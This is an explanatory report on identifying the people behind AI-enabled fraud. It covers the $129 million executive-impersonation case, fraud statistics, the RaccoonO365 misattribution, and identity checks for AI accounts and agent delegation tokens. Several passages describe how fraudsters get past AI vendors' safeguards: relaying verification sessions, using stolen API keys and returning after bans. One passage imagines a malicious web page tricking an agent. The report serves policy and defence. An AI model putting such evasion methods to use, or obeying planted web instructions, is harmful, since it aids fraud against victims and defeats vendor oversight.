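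According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. An employee would get a call from someone who looked or sounded like the company's chief executive and wanted help with a confidential transaction. The caller would refer the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom the scammers also impersonated, and the employee would wire money to an account the group controlled.

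The second impersonation was clever because hearing from a law firm may reassure an employee who doubts an unusual request from the boss. It also left more evidence, because each victim had at least two conversations with the group, sometimes with different impostors.

Prosecutors put the total loss at about $129 million. ABC News lists the losses of six victims, including two hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company, which together lost about $32 million, a quarter of the total. The FBI has asked other companies that may have been victims to come forward. Every new victim can provide the number of another receiving account, which might connect the group to payments that investigators haven't yet explained.

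Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, gives the most detail about who allegedly did what.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Supporting details made public |
|---|---|---|
| Soall | Usually played the lawyers | He had a script for imitating them; he also used the names "Seba Clarke" and "Rocky Balboa" |
| Hazan | Laundered the money | He boasted of having laundered $400 million since 1994; he used at least four aliases, including "Superman Cash" |
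| Sheetrit | None that is specific to him | None |

The script could be strong evidence against Soall if investigators found it on his phone or computer and its wording matched what several victims heard. Unlike a cloned voice, a script can connect calls in which the scammers pretended to be different people. It would be weaker evidence if Soall had only received it in a message, because other members of the group might have used it too. Greig does not say where the script came from.

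Since the callers allegedly used AI to copy other people's voices, investigators would have to show who was using the account or device that made each call. Records from the AI tool might help, but none of the published accounts names the tool or mentions any records from its maker.

Hazan's alleged boast is an admission about his occupation. It covers 30 years and more than three times the amount the group is accused of stealing, so it can't show by itself that he handled this money. Prosecutors need to connect him to the receiving accounts or to the cryptocurrency the group converted the funds into. The victims' payments went to accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China, so some of the account records are probably in countries that respond slowly to American requests. Hazan also has a 2008 conviction for conspiracy to commit bank fraud, but American courts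 generally don't let prosecutors use an old conviction to argue that a defendant probably committed a similar crime again.

The case against Sheetrit is the hardest to assess because none of the accounts describes anything he did separately from the others. The Justice Department lists no alias for him. To convict him of conspiracy, prosecutors have to prove that he knowingly joined the plan, but not that he spoke to a victim or moved money. He can then be held responsible for crimes that other members committed to carry it out. The evidence could be messages between the three men, a share of the proceeds or an accomplice's testimony, and an indictment doesn't have to disclose any of it.

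The aliases suggest that investigators had to match online accounts or contact names to people, but the Justice Department does not explain how. It is also unclear who was in charge. An FBI official said all three had orchestrated the scheme, but prosecutors also refer to other, unnamed conspirators. Soall's alleged work on the calls would make him an operator, while a launderer may be an organiser or simply work for a fee.

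Spanish police arrested Soall on 17 June and Hazan on 5 August, and British police arrested Sheetrit on 7 September. The indictment became public only after all three arrests, 20 weeks after the first. A secret indictment lets investigators wait until a suspect is in a country whose police will arrest him. A company that publishes a suspect's name gives up that advantage, which may be one reason Microsoft did not publish the names of two American suspects.

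Extradition requests for all three are pending. A British judge considering an American request doesn't decide whether the evidence would be enough to convict, so Sheetrit could be sent to New York before any court has examined in detail what ties him to the calls or the money.

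## How often does attribution succeed, and how does it go wrong?

Investigators in the $129 million case have named three men, who are awaiting extradition and may or may not be guilty. No agency seems to publish how often investigators name a suspect in AI-enabled fraud. The available statistics count complaints, charges and arrests, and only charges come close to measuring attribution.

### What the figures count

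In 2025, 22,364 of the FBI's 1,008,597 complaints were related to AI, or about 2%, based on the total in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The FBI thinks its AI count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, about 7%. That share seems low given that the scam-compound insiders said they used ChatGPT every day.

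The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost the same as the $39,000 average for online fraud complaints in general, so the size of the loss gives police no special reason to investigate AI cases first. The totals count victims' complaints, whether or not investigators open a case or arrest anyone.

In recent years, police in England and Wales have brought charges in a few thousand frauds a year out of about a million officially recorded, a rate well under 1%. By comparison, they charged or summonsed a suspect in 13% of knife-enabled offences in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026*.

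Many frauds never enter those records. ONS, Britain's statistics office, also asks a sample of people whether anyone has defrauded them, and its estimate for the year to March 2025 was the highest since it began asking in the year to March 2017. The survey implies roughly four million frauds a year, so a few thousand charges amount to about one for every thousand frauds. The survey is the better denominator because, as ONS acknowledges, the statistics regulator judged it the most reliable source on fraud.

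Most fraud reports never reach a detective, because a national centre screens them and refers only some to local forces. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* shows that referrals of fraud cases rose by 104% in a year, while the number of fraud cases that reached any outcome rose by 3%. Fraud investigations are slow, so some of the extra referrals may lead to charges later. But forces may not have had the staff to take them on.

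Charges are also an imperfect measure of attribution. Police may know who ran a scam but be unable to arrest them abroad, or they may charge a money mule and never learn who the organiser was.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a field for whoever allegedly deployed the system. In entries about scams, this field often contains only a generic label such as "scammers". An attribution success rate calculated from these entries would be misleadingly low, because the database relies mainly on news stories, and reporters often write about a scam when the victim comes forward, long before any arrest.

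Arrest totals have the opposite problem. TechSpot's *Interpol arrests 5,811 people, seizes $293 million in global scammer crackdown* (2026) gives the results of Interpol's Operation First Light 2026, which ran from January to April in 97 countries and territories. Police examined 152,808 cases, closed 23,715 and identified 15,606 suspects, about one for every ten cases. They made a little over one arrest for every three suspects. But a closed case may have ended in a refund or a decision to stop looking, and one suspect may account for hundreds of cases. The operation also covered scams of all kinds, with or without AI.

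In Eswatini, police arrested 82 people and found a full-scale replica of a Brazilian police station, with uniforms and signs, which the group used for video calls to victims. The replica is excellent evidence of what the group did, but identifying who called a particular Brazilian victim still requires matching a face, a recording or a payment to one of the 82.

The National's *UAE leads $39 billion global digital fraud crackdown* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates, Interpol and 30 countries made more than 900 arrests in a later operation against AI-driven and other digital fraud. This figure also doesn't show how many frauds the police could attribute to the people arrested.

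### Why published cases look better than the average

Almost everything known about attribution comes from cases in which it worked. Prosecutors unseal indictments once they have suspects, and journalists rarely write about failed searches. NRK's reporters spent two months on the wrong man, the one with the starry car ceiling, and this became public only because they later found a better suspect.

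Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has seized more than 9,000 malicious domains since 2014 and contributed to nearly 800 arrests, according to Microsoft's *Inside the takedown of RaccoonO365*. The article gives no figure for investigations that failed to identify anyone, or for arrested people the police later released.

Wrong attributions are even harder to see than failed ones, because they come to light only if somebody checks. If investigators name 100 people and are wrong about ten, a second, independent investigation of five cases chosen at random will find a mistake a little under half the time. On average, outsiders would then see an error rate of around 0.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

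### RaccoonO365: one phishing kit, two suspects

RaccoonO365 was a phishing kit that criminals rented by subscription. It imitated Microsoft's login pages to steal passwords, and its sellers later advertised an AI add-on called AI-MailCheck. On 16 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) identified Joshua Ogundipe, who lived in Nigeria, as the operation's leader and said he was believed to have written most of the code. The company had already sued him in New York and referred him to law enforcement for prosecution.

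The kit's phishing sites were hidden behind Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic and sells domain names. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft DCU’s Takedown of RaccoonO365* (2025), a republished post by the researcher Gary Warner, reports that Microsoft determined that Ogundipe controlled the relevant Cloudflare accounts. Microsoft also published his LinkedIn page. It said that the group had helped the attribution by accidentally revealing a secret cryptocurrency wallet, but did not explain how the wallet led to him.

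Warner tried to find the man independently by searching the social media contacts of the founder of the company whose logo appeared on the LinkedIn page. He found someone with a similar name two connections away from the founder, but called the match inconclusive. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Seizes 340 Websites Linked to Growing Phishing Subscription Service* (2025) reported that Ogundipe had not immediately answered a message sent to the email address in Microsoft's court filing.

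Nigerian police then investigated with help from Microsoft, the FBI and the US Secret Service. They arrested three men in September and October and announced the results on 18 December. Their main suspect was a different man, Okitipi Samuel, whom they accused of developing the kit and selling it on Telegram as "RaccoonO365" and "Moses Felix". GhanaWeb's *Police arrest Nigerian over cyberattack targeting Microsoft* (2025) quotes the police spokesman as saying that the other two, Joshua and James, "were victims of identity theft." TheNigeriaLawyer gives both men's surname as Ogundipe, and Microsoft's later article confirms that the arrested Joshua was the man the company had sued.

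| Evidence | Whom it pointed to | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare accounts | Ogundipe | Someone else could register them with his details |
| LinkedIn page | Ogundipe | It shows that a person with that name exists, not what he did |
| Identity file at a cryptocurrency exchange | Samuel | The account holder could be a mule or another victim of identity theft |
| Phones and laptops from the suspects' homes | Samuel, according to the police | Police say he had also exploited the other two men's devices |

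The police explanation would account for Microsoft's mistake, if it was one. Leadership's *Police Investigate Fraudsters Targeting Microsoft 365 Users* (2025) reports that Samuel allegedly used the email details of one of the arrested men, without consent, to register some of the accounts. An email address is strong evidence only if a stranger is unlikely to have entered it, as with the recovery email in Ana's case. Microsoft knew that the group registered domains under invented names and addresses. A real name among the false ones might have been a slip by the operator, but it could equally have been a stolen identity. If the police are right about the devices, even a login from Ogundipe's own computer would not have proved who the operator was.

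The money led to a better-verified record. Microsoft's investigators bought a kit for about $400 in bitcoin and traced the payment to an address at a Nigerian exchange, which Warner identifies as Bitnob. That address had received 132 payments worth almost $34,000. The police traced the scheme's wallets to Bitnob and Exodus, and said that identity records named Samuel as the sole beneficiary. These records probably came from Bitnob, since people can use Exodus's wallet software without proving who they are. Microsoft could trace the payment to the exchange on its own, but could not see the customer's name.

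The timing of one conversation also fits the police account. Leadership merges the first names of the two cleared men, but it dates their arrest to 20 September and Samuel's to 4 October. Warner contacted the kit's Telegram administrator after the sales channel went quiet, and his post shows the prices as of 22 September. If Ogundipe had been running the service alone, it would probably have stopped answering customers when he was arrested two days earlier. The support is modest because Microsoft described several associates who shared the work, including customer support, and one of them could have replied.

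Samuel has not been convicted, and no trial seems to have been reported by early December 2026. The police cleared the other two men while forensic work on Samuel's devices continued, and have not explained how he got access to the men's devices or whether the three knew each other. The Record asked the police and Microsoft what Samuel's role had been, but neither responded (*Nigeria arrests suspected RaccoonO365 phishing kit developer on tip from Microsoft, FBI*).

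Microsoft is not known to have publicly withdrawn its accusation. Its later article lists Ogundipe among the people arrested and calls Samuel the suspected ringleader, but omits the police finding that there was no evidence against Ogundipe. A reader would reasonably conclude that the arrest had confirmed Microsoft's claim. The Record reported that police had found no link between two of the arrested men and the scheme, then added that Ogundipe's whereabouts were unclear, apparently not realising that he was one of the two.

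### Forced workers

Investigators can also identify the right person but misjudge that person's role. In 2023 the UN human rights office reported credible estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to run online scams. Recruiters had lured many of them with fake job offers. The office also found that the authorities often treated these people as criminals or immigration offenders instead of victims.

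It is hard to tell from a chat log whether a scammer is willing or captive, because both follow the same script. Evidence about coercion has to come from other sources, such as debt records, testimony about guards and confiscated passports, or staff files like those the Poipet network left with OpenAI. Some cases are mixed. A worker may arrive willingly and later learn that leaving requires a ransom, or may earn better treatment by supervising other captives.

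UN guidance says states should not punish trafficking victims for crimes they committed because they were trafficked. To follow it, investigators have to interview workers before deciding what to do with them. During First Light, Palau deported 22 people after finding scam centres in two hotels. Any who had been forced to work there would have been valuable witnesses against the organisers, and deportation makes such witnesses much harder to reach.

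### Mules, stolen identities and planted clues

Payment records readily identify people, but many of them didn't run the scam. First Light froze 31,014 bank accounts, about two for every suspect. Some of the holders will be mules or victims of identity theft.

Handling large sums doesn't prove that someone runs a fraud. In Thailand, police arrested a 20-year-old whose cryptocurrency wallet had processed more than $122 million in ten months, but TechSpot treats the wallet as a mule account.

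Legitimate traders can look like launderers too. allAfrica's *Nigeria* describes a licensed currency dealer whose accounts a court restricted in a $667,000 fraud case. Police found that he had bought foreign currency from various people and sold it to customers, and a judge lifted the restrictions in July 2020. The article reads more like a publicity profile than a news report.

Hackers sometimes plant evidence to mislead investigators. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a forged detail that made it resemble the work of North Korean hackers, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Fraudsters seldom need to forge evidence like this because a stolen identity already leads investigators to someone else, just as the use of a stolen API key is billed to the key's owner.

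Scammers can also fake corroboration. Warner describes a man who was allowed to post in the RaccoonO365 Telegram channel and used at least five other usernames in his own channels. Warner suspects he was making it look as though several sellers vouched for each other. An investigator who counted those accounts as separate sources would be misled in the same way as the customers.

Publishing raw traces can cast suspicion on victims of hacking. Warner's post lists about 30 Gmail accounts used to register domains linked to the kit. Police say the kit's fake login pages were hosted using stolen or fraudulently obtained email addresses, so some of the accounts may belong to people whose email was hacked.

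### Accusations by online crowds

The best-known mistaken identification by an online crowd came after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. The FBI released photographs of two unidentified suspects, and users of the forum Reddit decided one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a university student who had been missing for a month. His name spread overnight on social media, where some journalists repeated it, and his family received abusive messages. By morning the police had identified the suspects as two brothers who had no connection to him. Tripathi's body was found a few days later, and Reddit apologised to the family.

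The crowd suspected Tripathi because he resembled the man in a grainy photograph and had disappeared. Thousands of people would have looked somewhat like that man, but the search for Tripathi had already made his face public. His disappearance was mostly why anyone had thought of him, though it seemed to confirm the resemblance. Likewise, a scammer's stolen profile picture leads people to the real person it shows, who matches it perfectly.

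Tripathi's name was cleared within hours because the police were under intense pressure to find the bombers and soon did. Someone whose photographs a romance scammer used could wait years to be cleared, since the police may never identify the scammer.

### What a wrongly accused person can do

Users banned by mistake can usually appeal to the AI vendor. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals, but neither has much reason to explain what triggered a ban, since the explanation would also help scammers avoid being banned. In the EU, a person can also demand human review of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. It is debatable whether losing a chatbot account qualifies, although it might for someone whose business depends on it.

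Losing a bank account is worse, and it may be harder to find out why it happened. British customers can complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to put things right. They can also ask to see and challenge an entry on Cifas, a database British firms use to share warnings about suspected fraud. A Cifas warning for letting someone else use an account can last six years and make it difficult to open another. American customers can dispute inaccurate entries in the reports that banks use to screen applicants. But banks' reports to FinCEN are secret so that guilty people aren't warned, which also prevents innocent people from responding to the suspicion.

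People who are sued can defend themselves if they hear about the case and can afford a lawyer. In 2021 Google sued two men whom it accused of running a network of hijacked computers. They didn't respond, so the court entered a default. According to SDNY Blog, the judge cancelled it after the men argued that they had a defence and had never been served. This gave them another chance to be heard, but the same judge later entered a default judgment against them.

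This protection is weaker for victims of identity theft. American courts may let a company notify foreign defendants by emailing the addresses attached to the disputed accounts. If a criminal opened those accounts with somebody else's details, the notice may go to an address the criminal controls, or to a stranger who mistakes a message about a New York lawsuit for phishing. In its Amadey notice, Microsoft advises defendants to consult their own lawyer. Doing so could cost an innocent person in Benin City, Nigeria, where the LinkedIn page placed Ogundipe, more than the kit's operator made from a typical customer in a year.

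American law generally bars defamation claims over allegations made in a lawsuit, though a company may have less protection for what it says in a press release. If a newspaper or blogger names the wrong person, that person can ask for a correction and then sue. If anonymous forum users made the accusation, American law usually shields the forum, so the accused person first has to identify the posters, through the same kind of subpoena that Microsoft uses to identify its John Doe defendants.

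## Would identity checks on AI accounts and agents help?

Today's identity checks would stop few scammers, mainly because most scammers are never asked to complete one. An AI vendor often knows its customers only by an email address and a payment card, and a scammer can invent or steal both. One remedy is to make customers prove who they are, as banks do, and some vendors and governments have moved partway towards this. Researchers have proposed a similar scheme for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as buying things or sending emails with little supervision.

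### What AI vendors ask for

Anthropic asks for proof of identity in only "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It may ask customers when they try to use certain capabilities, or during a routine check. It also asks some accounts that seem to be reselling Claude or operating from countries it doesn't serve, and bans them if they don't comply.

The customer has to photograph a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects scans, screenshots and digital IDs. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, a verification company, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to review an appeal. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic has not said what share of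 its users will be checked.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes checks for certain products, features and models, which may require proof of a business, a person's identity, or both. One person can verify only one account or organisation, and customers who fail keep the access they already had. OpenAI has stricter checks for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security researchers who want capabilities restricted on ordinary accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members must pass a government ID check and, since 1 September 2026, log in with a key stored on a physical device.

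Both companies concentrate their identity checks on sensitive capabilities and suspicious accounts, but scammers mostly want translation and friendly messages. The Date Bait staff could probably do most of their work today without verifying their identity. Advertising is an exception because OpenAI requires advertisers to verify a business, so a gang that wanted to advertise there would need at least a plausible company.

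### Cloud companies and domain sellers

A January 2021 executive order required the US Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal three years later, and BIS (2024), the department's export-control bureau, set a deadline of 29 April 2024 for comments. As of March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's catalogue of AI policies, still listed the rule as not enacted. The department seems to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn it.

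The proposed rule might have caused trouble for RedVDS, whose supposed owner was a company that didn't exist. It also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, which would have had to check their own customers. An American host that took this seriously could hardly have kept RedVDS as a customer, because RedVDS sold anonymity. But RedVDS also rented servers outside the United States, and it could have moved the rest of its business there.

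Since January 2026, a narrower American rule has required companies that receive certain advanced chips under an export licence for China to screen remote users of those chips (Federal Register, 2026). It does not cover the ordinary servers a gang might rent for a fake bank.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires domain name registries and registrars to keep accurate data on each domain's owner, including a name, email address and phone number, and to publish how they verify it. Member states had to write this into national law by October 2024, but most missed the deadline. The directive's preamble recommends verifying at least one way of contacting the owner, a check that a scammer with a working disposable email address would pass.

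NIS2 also requires registrars to answer justified requests for a domain owner's details within 72 hours, which may help investigators more. Even false details can link a scammer's websites to one another, as public WHOIS records once did.

### Identifiers and signed permission for AI agents

When an AI agent places an order or makes a phone call, the company at the other end may not know whose agent it is. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with a chatbot. The identifier would come with information such as the company running the system, past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the instance.

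In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it creates several sub-agents to make the calls, perhaps at different AI companies. The telephone company requires an identifier from each sub-agent and stores it with the call records. When victims complain, police can trace a call to the sub-agent that made it, then to the original agent and its user.

Chan and colleagues thought police could probably identify a scammer anyway by having internet providers trace network addresses, so identifiers would mainly save time. Identifiers could help more when a scammer uses a VPN, since the network address then doesn't reveal who the scammer is. But a scammer who takes that precaution would probably also look for an agent without an identifier. A user can also break the link between sessions by copying text from one into a new one by hand.

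An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether anyone gave it permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with their account at another. The system uses three tokens, or signed digital records. One identifies the user, and another describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, records what the user has authorised the agent to do and until when. It also contains references to the other two, such as hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent undetected.

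Official standards are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, asked for comments on how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The draft received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk in November. NIST was then still planning a project to demonstrate the technology.

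That project would begin with agents that companies use internally and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to start, because a company can control both the agents and the systems they use. But scammers' agents are in the excluded group, so the first results may not help much against fraud.

Payment companies have moved faster. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a Google protocol in which users authorise purchases with signed "mandates", a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents, and a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

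### One purchase by an agent

This invented example combines South and colleagues' tokens with mandates like Google's. Omar wants a website and tells his agent to rent a server for no more than $50.

1. Omar signs in to an identity provider, such as the company that runs his email, which issues a token for him.
2. His AI vendor registers the agent with the identity provider, and the agent gets its own token.
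3. Omar signs a delegation token that allows the agent to rent one server, spend up to $50 and act until midnight.
4. The agent picks a hosting company and presents the tokens. The host checks the signatures, the spending limit and the time.
5. Omar's phone shows him the order, a server for $38. He signs a mandate that contains a hash of the order, so a later change to the price or the seller would be detectable.
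6. The payment processor checks the mandate, makes sure nobody has used it before, pays the host and returns a receipt.

| Who has a record | What it contains | What it could show investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Omar's account and the agent's registration | A name, if the provider checked one |
| AI vendor | Omar's instructions and the agent's steps | What Omar wanted the server for |
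| Host | The tokens and the server's network address | Which agent rented the server, and on whose authority |
| Payment processor | The mandate, the receipt and the card | What Omar approved and who paid |

Three weeks later, a fake bank appears on the server. Police have only its network address, so they ask the host, whose tokens lead them to the identity provider and the AI vendor. Without the tokens, the host might have only the name the agent typed into a form, and nothing to connect the order with an AI account. The link to the account would be the scheme's main benefit, because Omar's instructions to the agent could show whether he meant to commit fraud.

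The tokens could also protect Omar. If a malicious web page had tricked his agent into trying to rent ten servers, the host should have refused. If the host had gone ahead anyway, the delegation token would show that Omar had allowed only one.

But every record in the table depends on Omar's first sign-in, for which South and colleagues would accept anything from an ordinary email account to a more robust digital identity. If the identity provider let someone register under an invented name, all four companies might have consistent, correctly signed records of a person who doesn't exist. Their agreement would count as only one clue. Even if the name is real, the signatures show only that someone with access to Omar's account approved the purchase, and that person may not have been Omar.

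The scheme also fails if agents can avoid it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a business that deals only with agents could require identifiers, but that this would be harder for one that also serves people. A host that rents servers through an ordinary web form can't easily tell whether a person or a program filled it in. A scammer could therefore have an agent pose as a human customer and leave no tokens.

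Chan and colleagues warn that someone could also attach another person's identifier to their own agent. If companies trusted identifiers too much, an innocent user might be accused and lack the expertise to explain what had gone wrong. Chan and colleagues think identifiers should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

### Forged, borrowed and stolen identities

OnlyFake's images would get past a check that accepts an uploaded picture. Anthropic's requirements are harder to meet because the customer needs a physical card and may need a selfie that matches it. Scammers can buy face-swapping software for the selfie, but getting a convincing plastic card takes more work than buying a $15 image.

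Fraudsters can also have a real person pass the check. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking hacker who sent victims to imitation verification pages that relayed each step to the genuine service. The victims passed the check with their own documents, and the hacker took over the verified session. Better forgery detection would not have helped, because the documents were real. The same hacker had software that opened accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces and automated steps for getting through identity checks. The hacker kept the verified accounts for later.

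Checks on businesses have a similar weakness. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. A vendor that checked the shell company's registration number might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person could be more useful than the document check itself, because a gang would need a different person's documents for each account. Scam workers reported prices of $70 to $100 per identity document, so documents for 40 accounts would cost $2,800 to $4,000, plus the cost of getting past the selfie checks. The Date Bait gang could probably have paid this from a few days' income.

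The limit would be a bigger problem for services that need many accounts. Anthropic found that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, used 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Finding 273 people to show a passport and take a selfie in that time would be difficult and conspicuous. Account resellers also need a constant supply of new accounts, so checks could raise their prices or put some out of business, which would affect the scammers who buy from them.

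A borrowed identity can still be a lead. If one person took selfies for five accounts, or five people used the same phone, the verification company might notice. Police could then ask the people involved who recruited them, as they do with money mules. But police would have to treat the verified name as cautiously as the name on a mule's bank account. They might not, because a passport check makes an account look like much stronger evidence of who typed the messages than it is.

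Identity checks also don't stop people from using stolen API keys. The French-speaking activist who broke into political websites used software that blended his requests with those of the keys' owners, which made the theft harder to notice. If vendors checked more customers, accounts that had already passed would become more valuable to thieves.

### Returning after a ban

The operator of the platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models returned within days of a ban. Anthropic found that within weeks the operator was using ordinary consumer subscriptions, registered under new identities, to develop the platform, while its users still reached Claude through other companies.

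A scam gang could do the same, although this was not a fraud case. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the new identities had to pass a document check, and most consumer accounts don't require one. The case is therefore better evidence that bans are weak without identity checks than that identity checks fail.

A vendor that had checked a customer's passport could recognise it when the customer came back with a new email address, card and computer. This would work only at that vendor unless companies shared lists of people they had banned. They already share some leads. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after being caught, which led Anthropic to a political propaganda campaign in Kenya.

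A shared list of names would be a much bigger step. It would resemble Britain's Cifas database, but AI companies' customers have no equivalent of the Financial Ombudsman Service to complain to if a company lists them by mistake.

Vendors can't check the users of open-weight models. Anthropic banned a consultant, probably based in Mali, who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so the ban stopped the development work but not the surveillance. A scam gang could similarly use a commercial model to write its software and an open-weight model to talk to victims.

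Stricter checks could push more gangs towards open-weight models. Vendors would then lose evidence they now get, such as the lists of fines and debts that the Poipet network typed into ChatGPT. Staff records like these may help investigators even when the account is under a false name.

### Privacy and exclusion

A vendor might prefer to check the identities of only suspicious customers, even though it would miss more scammers, because most customers are honest and checking everyone would wrongly turn away many of them. As an invented example, suppose a vendor has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to scammers, and its check stops half of the scammers but wrongly rejects 1% of honest customers. Checking everyone would stop 50 scammers and turn away about 10,000 honest people. Checking only 1,000 suspicious accounts, 50 of which belonged to scammers, would stop 25 scammers and turn away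 about ten honest people.

Universal checks would also affect the many people who use ChatGPT to identify scams. Someone unsure about a message from a new online friend may not bother to find a passport before asking about it.

Some people can't pass because they have no suitable document. OpenAI accepts only unexpired documents from countries on its list. Others may fail for reasons they never learn. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had refused access to advanced models after the ID check confirmed a driving licence as genuine. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but according to OpenAI's guidance, staff can't override a result or explain a particular decision. The harm is limited for now, because customers who fail can continue with the models they already use.

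Privacy advocates worry about AI companies collecting identity documents from millions of people, according to ID Tech Wire. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics, so a leak linking those conversations to passports would be unusually harmful. The French-speaking activist's case shows how leaked records can be used. Anthropic says he combined tens of millions of rows of data, including national health identifiers, into a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement he opposed.

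Anthropic replies that it uses the documents only to confirm identity and meet legal obligations, that it doesn't train models on them, and that its contract limits what Persona can do with them. These promises address misuse by the two companies, but not theft or a government that uses legal process to find out who asked a chatbot about a protest. Storing the images at Persona gives some protection by keeping them apart from the conversations, but thieves who broke into one verification firm could get the documents of many companies' customers.

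Agent identifiers have their own privacy problems. Chan and colleagues compare them to cookies, because businesses could use them to track an agent across services and learn its user's habits. In South and colleagues' scheme, the identity provider could see which services each agent visits. They suggest giving every service a different identifier for the same user. Another option is a credential that reveals only what the service needs, so Omar's host could confirm that he had approved up to $50 without learning his name.

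### Proving personhood without giving a name

South and colleagues also draw on a 2024 proposal for "personhood credentials", which would show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing who. An issuer, such as a government office, would check that Omar is a real person and hasn't already received a credential. When he signed up with an AI vendor, his phone would prove that he had a valid credential and send a code unique to him and that vendor, which would be the same every time he signed up there. A different vendor would get a different code, so the two couldn't match their records of him, and the issuer wouldn't learn where he had used the credential.

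Identity checks would solve much of the problem of banned users returning. A vendor that banned Omar could block his code, and he couldn't open 40 accounts by himself. The checks could also show that several accounts belonged to one person, which would help an investigator assemble an activity cluster.

But a scam compound has many real people, and managers who control workers' passports could probably make those workers use their credentials. If there were several issuers, one person might also get several credentials.

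The credential also wouldn't let police identify the user. A warrant to the vendor would produce a code that matched nothing elsewhere, and the issuer couldn't link it to a person. The designers could let a court unmask a user by giving somebody a key that links codes to people, but dissidents and whistleblowers would then have to trust the keyholder and every government that could pressure the keyholder.

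## Where should the capacity to attribute sit?

Whoever held the key to a personhood credential could identify its user without anyone else's help. In most AI-enabled fraud today, no single party can identify the operator, because each party with evidence lacks something the others have.

| | Model vendors | Hosting providers | Banks and exchanges | Amateurs and journalists | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
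| What they see | Prompts, files, staff records | Servers, domains, logins | Payments and devices | Public traces and leaks | Whatever they seize or demand |
| Verified name | Rarely | Rarely | Usually, but often a mule's | Rarely | Yes, from other people's files |
| Legal power to get more | Medium | Medium | Medium | None | High at home, low abroad |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Days | Minutes to days | Months | Months to years |
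| Incentive to look | Mixed | Low | High where they must refund victims | High, for a few cases | High, but short of staff |
| Accountability for error | Low | Low | Medium | Uneven | High if there is a trial |

Model vendors can have the fullest view of how a gang works, as the Poipet network's lists of debts and fines showed. The hosts behind RedVDS each saw only some of its machines. A bank may notice that one phone controls a dozen mules' accounts, but it can't read the messages that brought the money in. NRK's reporters relied on data from the scammers' server and on what Darcula's developer had accidentally revealed. Police can combine evidence from several sources, as they did in Nigeria with exchange records and the suspects' laptops.

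Banks and exchanges are the most likely to have an operator's verified name, and police can demand a bank's file. In the RaccoonO365 case, identity records behind a cryptocurrency wallet pointed to Samuel after Microsoft had named someone else. Anthropic asks few customers for a passport, and the company that supposedly ran RedVDS didn't exist. NRK got its suspect's identity card, but reporters can't count on getting one.

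Microsoft pursued Storm-2139 through a lawsuit, and a hosting company could sue in the same way. American banks can share information with each other about suspected money laundering. NRK had to ask a Norwegian bank for help and could not have compelled it to cooperate. Police can get warrants, but the $129 million impersonation case required arrests in both Spain and Britain.

Anthropic's systems banned two North Korean accounts immediately, and hosts took most RedVDS machines offline within a week. A British bank can hold a payment as soon as it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. NRK, by contrast, investigated for more than a year, and the first arrest in the $129 million case came almost two years after the scheme allegedly began.

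The incentive to trace fraudsters depends mainly on who pays for the fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. An AI vendor or host has no such duty and loses a paying customer when it bans a scammer, although a vendor also has a reputation to protect. Journalists investigate thoroughly, but only cases that make a story. Police have strong reasons to investigate, but they charge someone in very few frauds.

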